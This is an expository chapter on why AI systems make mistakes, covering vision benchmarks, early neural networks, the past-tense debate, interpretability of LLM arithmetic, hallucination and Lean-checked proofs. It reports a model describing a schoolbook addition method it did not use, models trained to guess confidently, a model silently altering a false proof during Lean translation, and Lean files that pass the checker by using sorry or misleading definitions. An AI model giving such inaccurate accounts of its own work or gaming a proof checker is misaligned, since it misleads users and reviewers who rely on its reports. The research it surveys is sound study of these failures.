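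### Seeing and reasoning in current models

Current models have trouble with pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with small variations. The team tested 18 models without letting them search the web or run code.

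The five best models answered about 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The team also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. A model that was right 99% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, would get sixteen in a row only 85% of the time. But only about half of the five models' shortfall came from occasional slips. The rest came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

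Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture and miscounting objects. Another language model assigned these labels, though a second one gave nearly the same share. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, also found weaknesses across the models it covered. In *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can work out a spatial arrangement from an image, the largest group of errors came from misperceiving or misreconstructing the image, ahead of errors in reasoning.

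In Kelly and colleagues' study, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest skills, though people found both easy. People's scores cannot be compared directly with the models', because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, then removed those that too many people got wrong. The order of difficulty is still informative, and it fits Hofstadter's old complaint that researchers underrated recognition because it comes so easily to people.

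A test by Kelly and colleagues fits less well with the claim that perception and reasoning cannot be separated. They ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with less and with more reasoning before each answer. More reasoning raised its score for sixteen correct answers in a row from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A system can evidently reason well about text and still interpret pictures badly. But reasoning did little to make up for a bad description of the picture, as Chalmers and colleagues would have expected.

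Their claim was mainly about choosing the right concepts for a situation, and the study offers only a little evidence on this. It has no results on analogies because none of the analogy questions passed the checks for difficulty and clarity. But in about 8% of the wrong answers, a model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question. For instance, when one crucial detail of a well-known riddle was changed, a model might read every word correctly and still give the textbook solution to the original. People make this kind of mistake too. When the team asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

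## Neural networks that learn and make mistakes, 1943 to 2026

AM and Copycat worked with concepts that people had written by hand. A neural network gets most of its abilities from examples, and its designers often cannot predict its mistakes. The first artificial neurons nevertheless came directly from formal logic, even though such networks seem very different from axioms and rules of inference.

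### Neurons as statements

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts treated the firing of a nerve cell as a statement that is true or false. In their simplified account, a cell fires when enough of the cells connected to it have just fired, unless an inhibiting cell stops it. A cell that needs two signals works like "and", a cell that needs only one works like "or", and inhibition works like "not". They described their nets of cells in a notation from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, with additions from *Principia Mathematica*, which later supplied the Logic Theorist's problems.

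One of their examples is an illusion. If something cold touches the skin for just a moment, people feel heat. McCulloch and Pitts designed a net that does the same, with two receptors in the skin and two cells that stand for the sensations:

- The "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago.
- The "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor fired both one step ago and two steps ago.

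If the cold receptor fires once, at step 0, the "heat" cell fires at step 3. The "cold" cell never fires, because it needs two signals in a row. Every cell has followed its rule, but the net registers heat from a cold object. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that what we perceive depends on how the net between the senses and the sensation is built. Their paper showed that a system can make mistakes even when each part follows its rule exactly, decades before Hofstadter made the point about computers.

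The connections in these nets never change. McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning alters real nerves permanently, but they showed that any net that learns has an equivalent imaginary net with fixed connections. They added that this equivalence was mathematical and did not explain learning.

### Machines that need training

Turing wanted to start with a machine that has almost no organisation and has to be taught. The 1948 report in which he told the story about Gauss describes "unorganised machines", made of simple units wired together at random. Each unit takes two signals and sends out a 0 if both were 1, and a 1 otherwise. In one version, every connection has a switch that a teacher can set from outside. Turing believed that with enough units, suitable training could turn such a machine into a universal one, and he suggested that a baby's cortex might be a machine of this kind.

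Turing also described a machine that learns from reward and punishment. Its table of instructions is mostly blank. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it picks an action at random and records it tentatively. A "pain" signal erases all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing trained one on paper but found his method disappointing because it was too unlike how people teach children. The report did not appear in print until 1968, fourteen years after his death, so it had little influence on the first generation of neural networks.

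Those networks, such as Rosenblatt's perceptron, had connections of varying strength instead of switches. The learning procedure for a single unit is short:

1. Add up the weights (the connection strengths) of all the inputs that are on. The unit comes on if the total is greater than its threshold.
2. If the unit is right, change nothing.
3. If it stayed off and should have come on, raise the weight of each active input by 1 and lower the threshold by 1.
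4. If it came on and should have stayed off, do the reverse.

For example, a unit might decide whether to add "-ed" to a verb. It should do so for "walk" but not for "sing". Input A is on for every verb, and input B is on for verbs that end in "-ing". Both weights and the threshold start at 0.

| Verb | Total | Threshold | Adds "-ed"? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0 | 0 | no (wrong) | A becomes 1, threshold −1 |
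| sing | 1 | −1 | yes (wrong) | A becomes 0, B −1, threshold 0 |
| walk | 0 | 0 | no (wrong) | A becomes 1, threshold −1 |
| sing | 0 | −1 | yes (wrong) | A becomes 0, B −2, threshold 0 |
| walk | 0 | 0 | no (wrong) | A becomes 1, threshold −1 |
| sing | −1 | −1 | no (right) | none |
| walk | 1 | −1 | yes (right) | none |

The unit now handles both verbs. But "ping" also turns on both inputs, so the unit wrongly leaves off the "-ed" in "pinged". This error comes from the one "-ing" verb in the training examples, not from anything a programmer wrote.

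Networks with several layers need a subtler procedure, which became popular in the 1980s. The program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the total error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Language models learn this way too.

### The past-tense model

The debate over what networks learn came to be centered on English verbs. Young children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". They also say that someone "ricked" yesterday if an experimenter tells them that "to rick" is a verb. Since children rarely hear "goed" and have never heard "ricked", psychologists had taken these forms as evidence that children learn a rule.

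Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, set out to produce rule-like behaviour without an explicit rule. They compared their idea to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular pattern, but the pattern forms because balls of wax press against each other, not because the wax contains the rule.

Their network has 460 input units for the sound of the verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stands for a combination of three features in neighbouring sounds, rather than for a word, an ending or a rule. One, for example, comes on when a word contains a vowel between a stop consonant such as k and a nasal one such as m, as "came" does. Every input connects to every output, which makes 211,600 weights, all starting at 0. The learning procedure is the one in the table, except that chance plays a part in whether a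 unit comes on, and a higher total makes it more likely to.

Rumelhart and McClelland divided 506 verbs into three groups by frequency:

| Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 2 | 8 | 10 rounds of training alone, then 190 more with the next group |
| 410 of medium frequency | 334 | 76 | 190 rounds of training |
| 86 less frequent | 72 | 14 | testing only |

After the first ten rounds, the network did well on its ten verbs. When the other 410 were added, its performance on the irregular verbs dropped. For about the next twenty rounds, incorrect forms like "gived" and "gaved" had more support in the output than correct forms like "gave". The correct forms then slowly recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

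A much smaller network, trained on patterns of three numbers, shows why this happens. The first number is from 1 to 3, the second is from 4 to 6, and the third is 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two numbers and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. One of the 18 patterns, 1-4-7, is an exception and stays as it is. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on just 2-5-8 and 1-4-7, and it learned both fairly well. Then they trained it on all 18. After ten rounds it was treating 1-4-7 like the rest, because the other 17 patterns were pushing the weights towards the swap. The weights began to adjust to the exception only when the network had nearly stopped making mistakes on the other patterns. After 500 rounds it got 1-4-7 right almost every time.

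The 86 new verbs tested whether the large network had learned anything general. It produced "wept" and "clung", which it had not been trained on, as well as "catched" and "digged". It also gave some answers that no child would, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that children don't apply rules perfectly either. In Jean Berko's classic 1958 study, kindergarten and first-grade children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time.

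### What Pinker and Prince objected to

*On Language and Connectionism* (1988), by Steven Pinker, a psychologist at MIT, and Alan Prince, a linguist at Brandeis University, is the best-known reply. They praised the model as unusually explicit but attacked nearly every part of it.

One objection to Rumelhart and McClelland's model was that it scored badly on new verbs. For six of the 72 new regular verbs, including "jump" and "pump", which adults handle easily, it produced no past-tense form strong enough to count. For 18 others, it produced at least one wrong form that was strong enough. It got the remaining 48, or 67%, right. Rumelhart and McClelland had reported 60, or 83%, because they counted a verb as a success if the correct form was strong enough, even when a wrong form was too. Both figures are low for a model that had been trained on 336 regular verbs at least 190 times each.

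Other objections concern how the network codes words. It represents a word only by the short combinations of sounds the word contains, so it cannot distinguish two words of the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"). In the sound code from which its units derive, "slit" and "silt" have nothing in common. And because the network receives only sounds, it must give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although the correct forms are "rang" and "wrung".

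The most damaging objection was about errors such as "goed". Regular verbs made up 20% of the network's training verbs in the first ten rounds and 80% afterwards, and its errors began exactly at the switch. Pinker and Prince found in records of four children's speech that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. The training schedule therefore caused the network's relapse, but something else must explain the children's.

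They also denied that such errors are evidence against rules. They sketched a learner that forms explicit rules and gives each one a strength. From "tip" and "tipped" it guesses that verbs ending in p add a t sound. After "walk" and "walked" it widens the rule, and each new regular verb makes the rule stronger. At some point the rule becomes stronger than what the learner knows about "speak", and the learner says "speaked". So a program made entirely of rules can also make mistakes that nobody wrote into it, and we can't tell from an error like "goed" which kind of system made it.

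Looking inside the network does not settle whether it uses rules, either. Pinker and Prince conceded that nobody can point to a rule among its weights, but remarked that the same is true of the circuit diagram of a computer running a theorem prover. To show that the past-tense network had no rules at any level of description, Rumelhart and McClelland needed its behaviour to differ from what rules would produce. It differed most clearly in outputs such as "membled", which also differed from what people say.

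### What later networks changed

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, repeated the experiment with a type of network designed for machine translation. It reads a verb one sound at a time and writes the past tense the same way, so it has no trouble with order or repetition. They used 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular, and kept a tenth of them for the final test. The network got about 99% of the unseen regular verbs right. When it failed on an unseen irregular verb, it always produced a form like "throwed", as people tend to do with a verb they don't know. It got "slung" right, presumably because it had seen "clung" and "flung".

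They compared the network with a program that learns explicit rules. That program was right about every new regular verb but never preferred an irregular form, even for verbs it had trained on. The network had no general relapse like the one in 1986, because the mix of verbs stayed the same throughout, but it did go back and forth on individual verbs. It switched between "clung" and "clinged" several times before settling on "clung", which resembles what some researchers have seen in children.

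High accuracy does not make the network a good model of people, though. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (*Are we there yet?*, 2019) trained the same kind of network repeatedly, with different random starting weights, and compared its answers on invented verbs with those of human volunteers. All the copies were almost perfect on real verbs, but their agreement with people on invented ones varied widely, with correlations for regular forms from 0.15 to 0.56 (1 would be a perfect match in rank order). Kirov and Cotterell had reported 0.48 from a single network. Corkery and colleagues then treated fifty copies as fifty volunteers and pooled their answers, but an older rule-based model still matched people better.

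Studies of newer networks have had similar results. Some Spanish verbs use an unusual stem in a set of forms that neither sound nor meaning explains, such as *pongo* ("I put") and *ponga*, but not *pones* ("you put"). *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) and *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) both tested transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on this pattern. The networks learned the pattern but did not generalize it as people do, and in the 2025 study they over-extended it. These were small networks trained only on verbs, so the results are weak evidence about language models trained on much of the internet.

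Some evidence from full-sized language models fits what Hofstadter would have expected. English turns some adjectives into nouns with "-ness" and others with "-ity". *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) took two theories of how people choose between such endings, one based on rules and one on analogy with similar words. It fitted both to the text that a language model had learned from, then compared them with the model's choices. Analogy played a larger part in those choices than researchers had thought.

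Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the past-tense debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had "won". Pinker and Prince were right about the 1986 network, but several of their objections applied to its crude coding of words and not to neural networks in general. Neural networks can learn the English past tense from examples, but whether children learn it that way is still open.

### How language models add

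Hofstadter claimed that an exact machine need not reason exactly. Arithmetic tests this claim more cleanly than the past tense does, because people disagree about how to describe the past tense but agree on the sum of 36 and 59. To print one piece of text, a language model with eight billion weights performs roughly sixteen billion multiplications and additions, which the processor carries out correctly apart from rounding. The processor can add 36 and 59 with a single instruction, but none of the model's sixteen billion operations is that addition, so the model's answer may still be wrong.

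In 2024 and 2025, three groups traced what happens inside the network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied several models that anyone can download, chiefly a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. To find which parts mattered, they ran the model on one problem, replaced the activity of some parts with activity recorded during another problem, and checked whether the answer changed. Within the parts that did the calculating, about 1.5% of the units in each layer were enough for most of the calculation.

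Each of these units responded to a simple pattern. One might become active when the answer lies between 150 and 180, another when the first number is even, and a third when the answer ends in 8. Each unit makes some answers slightly more likely, but none calculates anything precisely. For 226 − 68, these three clues fit the right answer, 158, but also 168 and 178, so the model needs more clues to single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". If too few clues point to the right answer, the model gives a wrong one.

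Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how language models store numbers in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They had three small models add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The most accurate was right about 98% of the time and the other two roughly 80%. All three represented a number as a set of positions on dials, along with a rough measure of its size. One dial goes round once every ten numbers and another once every hundred.

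To add two numbers on a dial, one adds their angles. On the ten-dial, 36 is at 6, or 216 degrees, and 59 is at 9, or 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, so the hand points to 5. On the hundred-dial, 129.6 and 212.4 degrees add up to 342, which is 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that the models combine their dials in much this way. This also explains why many of the models' wrong answers were off by exactly ten, since such an answer is right on the ten-dial and only slightly off on the hundred-dial.

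These two accounts may be compatible, since a unit that responds to answers ending in 8 could be taking its input from the ten-dial. Neither account describes the method children learn at school.

The third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network from units that respond to things a person can recognise, then traced which units influenced which. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something like "a number near 36" and "a number near 60". The other worked like a memorised table of last digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and together the two paths gave 95. The units for 6 and 9 also became active in text that contained no written sum, for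 instance where the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the network had used a different one. It had learned to add by being corrected on examples and to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and nothing in its training forced the explanation to match the method. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which human volunteers similarly gave confident but wrong reasons for their own choices.

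Lindsey and colleagues said their tracing method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it relies on a substitute network that only approximates the real one. All the models in these studies are now old. But the three groups used different methods on different models, and none found a model carrying out a single exact procedure for addition.

Current models avoid most of this trouble by writing out their work. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, more reasoning made Gemini 4 Carbon far more reliable on mathematical and symbolic questions, even though it could not run code. Long calculations remain risky because the chance of an error grows with each step. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 400 single-digit products. If a model got each one right 99.9% of the time, it would get all 400 right only 67% of the time.

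Tools nearly eliminate the problem. The model writes a line of code, and an ordinary program multiplies the numbers exactly, provided the code specifies the right calculation. Hofstadter joked in 1979 that a thinking machine would have no access to the level that does its arithmetic. A language model with a calculator can use the computer's exact arithmetic, but only from outside, by entering the problem as a person would.

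### Why models give false answers

Language models make mistakes in arithmetic, which are easy to check. They also state false facts in the same confident tone as true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues, explains mathematically why this happens.

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. It can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have none, so it can learn a birthday only if the training text includes it, preferably many times. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least about as high as the share of them that occur only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

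A model could still answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing on tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has about one chance in 365 of earning a point, which is better than none, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If the penalty is three points, a model that is 50% sure of its answer loses one point on average by giving it (0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1), and answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 75% sure.

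Recent measurements fit the idea that guessing is largely a matter of training. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models hard factual questions that they may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of false answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

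These rates measure how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so Astra's 59% does not mean it is wrong on 59% of all questions. If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 false answers and declines 16 times, while the one with a rate of 4% gives one or two false answers and declines the rest. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless, so the rate is meaningful only alongside the number of correct answers. Still, the rates of leading models would hardly differ by a factor of fifteen if false answers were an unavoidable result of building a reasoner out of a neural network.

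### Hofstadter's changing view of language models

Neural networks that learn from text seem to support Hofstadter's reply to Nagel and Newman. They run on exact machines, yet they guess, rely heavily on resemblance and make mistakes that no rule in the program specifies. Hofstadter was nevertheless one of the harshest critics of these networks for years.

In a 2018 article for The Atlantic, "The Shallowness of Google Translate", Hofstadter tested the program on a sentence about a couple who own two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. The French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so a word-by-word translation loses the point of the sentence, as Google's did. A human translator would notice the problem and find another way to say it. Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without understanding that words stand for anything.

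Hofstadter was just as dismissive of GPT-3 in The Economist in June 2022. He and his colleague David Bender had asked it nonsensical questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea. His examples were well chosen, but they showed only how one model behaved when nobody had trained it to object to silly questions.

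A year later he had changed his mind about a great deal. In an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, published in the summer of 2023, he described watching his core beliefs collapse as "a very traumatic experience". He had thought machines with human-level intelligence were probably hundreds of years away. Now he feared they would soon far surpass people, and he said the thought depressed him every day.

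Hofstadter still disliked what the models wrote. In July 2023 The Atlantic published his response to an essay about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which GPT-4 had written in his name. He found the essay full of generic phrases and unlike both his style and the true story. It is consistent to think that GPT-4 imitated him badly and that its successors may outthink everyone, but the two pieces show how unsettled his view had become within a few weeks.

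He changed his mind about how soon machines would think and what they would look like inside, but he had never doubted that a computer could in principle think. He told Kim he was most surprised that signals in these networks travel only from input to output, because he had always believed that deep thought needs loops. Signals do travel one way while a language model calculates each word. But each word it prints becomes part of the input for the next, so the whole process contains a loop, and a model that reasons at length before it answers may repeat this loop thousands of times.

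## Learned models that search and formal systems that check, 2020 to 2026

Language models make mistakes, and a long proof has many steps where they can make one. If the proof is written in a formal system, a program can check every step and reject the invalid ones. From 2020 onwards, researchers used neural networks to suggest steps and formal systems to check them.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

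A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), so the author of a new proof can cite known results instead of starting from the axioms.

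Lean's formal system is a type theory, a distant descendant of the one Russell devised after finding the contradiction in Frege's system. Every expression has a type. The expression 2, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and the expressions of that type are its proofs. To prove a statement, one supplies an expression of that type, called a proof term. The kernel, a small part of Lean, works out the term's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

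A pseudonymous author, Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a very short example:

`theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement follows the colon, and the proof term follows `:=`. The term `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", proves anything of the form a = a. Here the two sides look different, so the kernel has to calculate. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a step S to the next number, so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0, much like the rows of hyphens in the pq-system. Addition has two rules: a + 0 is a, and a + Sb is S(a + b). The calculation goes as follows:

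1. SS0 + SS0 becomes S(SS0 + S0) by the second rule.
2. This becomes SS(SS0 + 0) by the second rule again.
3. This becomes SSSS0 by the first rule.

Both sides are now the same, so Lean accepts the proof. If we change the 4 to a 5, the kernel compares SSSS0 with SSSSS0 and rejects the proof because they differ. (In practice it uses faster built-in arithmetic.) The rejection shows only that this term does not prove this statement. But Lean also accepts a proof that 2 + 2 is not 5, so if its system is consistent, no term proves 2 + 2 = 5.

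The kernel checks the proof against the statement as written, which may differ from what the author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. The example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

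That mistake would soon be noticed, because no proof of the statement would pass. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Sonny tested seven small files that Lean compiles without error, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Two of the seven rely on an unproved assumption, which anyone can find by having Lean list the axioms used. Lean has a standard placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, as Abramov (2025) explains in *The Math Is Haunted*. Three other files use misleading definitions or types. No checker rejects these, because what they prove is correct under the altered definitions, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice. Similarly, the truth of the theorems in Hofstadter's enlarged pq-system depended on the meaning of q.

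### A loop of guesses and checks

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They give Lean commands called tactics, such as "use induction on n", and another part of the software turns these into a term. The kernel then checks the term, so errors in the tactics or in that part of the software cannot cause Lean to accept an invalid proof. A neural network can therefore supply the tactics, even if it is unreliable.

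Suppose the goal is to prove that 0 + n = n for every n. Lean's rules for addition give n + 0 = n directly, but not this. A typical system works as follows:

1. Lean prints the goal as text. The network reads it and suggests several tactics, each with a probability.
2. The program tries them. The tactic `rfl` fails, because neither rule for addition applies to 0 + n while n is unspecified.
3. Induction succeeds. It replaces the goal with two new ones: 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + Sk = Sk on the assumption that 0 + k = k.
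4. The program chooses which goal to work on, often with the help of the network's estimate of how hard each one is.
5. The first goal now follows by `rfl`. For the second, the network suggests turning 0 + Sk into S(0 + k) and then replacing 0 + k with k, which leaves Sk = Sk.
6. No goals remain, so the kernel checks the complete term.
7. The successful steps become training examples, which make the network more likely to suggest similar steps for similar goals.

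The Logic Theorist worked in much the same way in 1956, except that it had no training and relied on a few heuristics written by people. Good guesses greatly reduce the combinatorial explosion. If the right step is always among the network's first two suggestions, the program needs to try at most 256 sequences of eight steps, compared with 100 million if it had ten choices at each step. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so very long proofs need even better guesses or a way to split the proof into lemmas.

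A bad suggestion wastes computing time but cannot make a false theorem pass. The kernel is also useful for training because it checks proofs without anyone having to read them.

### GPT-f, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI described GPT-f, a language model that wrote proofs for the Metamath proof assistant. A step in Metamath consists of an earlier theorem or axiom and the expressions to substitute for its variables. GPT-f had to generate those expressions, including the p needed to derive q by detachment from p and "p implies q". Wang had chosen his method in 1958 because it avoided guessing such a p.

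Polu and Sutskever first trained GPT-f to predict the steps in proofs that people had written. They then had it attempt proofs itself and used the results to train it to estimate which goals it could prove. It proved 56% of a set of theorems held back from training, compared with 21% for the best earlier program. Metamath's users added 23 of GPT-f's proofs to their library because the proofs were shorter than the existing ones.

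Geometry had very few formal proofs for a model to learn from. Trieu Trinh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, addressed this shortage in 2024 with AlphaGeometry. They had a program draw random diagrams and deduce everything it could about each one. For each conclusion, the program worked backward to find which points the proof needed. If the proof needed a point that the statement did not mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million training examples without any human proofs.

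Constructions matter because deduction alone often gets stuck. Suppose triangle ABC has AB equal to AC, and the goal is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry's deduction program applies fixed rules until it finds nothing new. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. Adding a point doesn't change what is true of the original triangle, so it can't make the proof invalid.

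AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for school students. Its deduction program solved only 14 without the language model, or 18 with human-written rules for constructions. The average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works in Lean and on other kinds of problems. Thomas Hubert and colleagues published the full description in *Nature* in November 2025. They first trained the network on code, mathematical text and about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. To get many more problems, they had a language model translate about a million from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement and could learn from either result. It lost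 one point for each tactic it used, so its training favoured short proofs.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, and trained on them before returning to the original. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. However, experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for some of them, whereas contestants had nine hours for all six.

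### Gold medals in ordinary prose

A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. Both scored 35 points, which was enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limits and without a formal checker. Official graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The start-up Harmonic also reported solving five, with proofs in Lean.

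A computer therefore does not have to work inside a formal system to do mathematics well, any more than a person does. But someone still has to read the proofs. Finding readers was easy for six problems, but by October 2026 OpenAI was releasing 722 mathematics papers at once. Buzzard reports that about 45% came with some Lean code, and that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without any because of a sign error.

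### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point at which a quantity such as speed grows without limit in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of a million dollars. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that a singularity can form. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

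According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company's agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and a Lean version took another 17 hours. But OpenAI had begun the effort after hearing rumours that others had solved such problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions for almost a year, with much help from language models. Tao (2026) writes in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that they had built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A dispute over credit followed. The agents' four days of work were extraordinary, but people had already made progress that suggested the problem could soon be solved. In November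 Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, published a proof that a singularity can form even without an outside force.

OpenAI published its proof as a paper and as Lean code, and the two do not match. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that a lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. Another estimate has a different form and a different proof in each version. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they agree that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they argue that this does not show the written argument is correct.

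They illustrate this with a simpler case, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a language model a false proof that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof was valid, but it was not evidence that the original proof was correct.

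A paper's Lean code sometimes proves less than the paper does. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of OpenAI's October papers does not state the main theorem, though he notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. One of the papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on. Riemann extended it to complex numbers and found that the points where it equals zero determine how the primes are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

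A standard formula estimates 37,607,950,281 primes up to a trillion. The true number is 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is too high by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error is below 1.1 million, and that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of similar functions. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof owes a good deal to Alpöge's knowledge of number theory, which he used to guide Claude repeatedly over months of work. By contrast, most of the results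 that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof just eight days earlier. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four:

| Question | Answer for Alpöge's proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what it should? | Yes. It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts had examined |
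| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Yes. Two comparison programs found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

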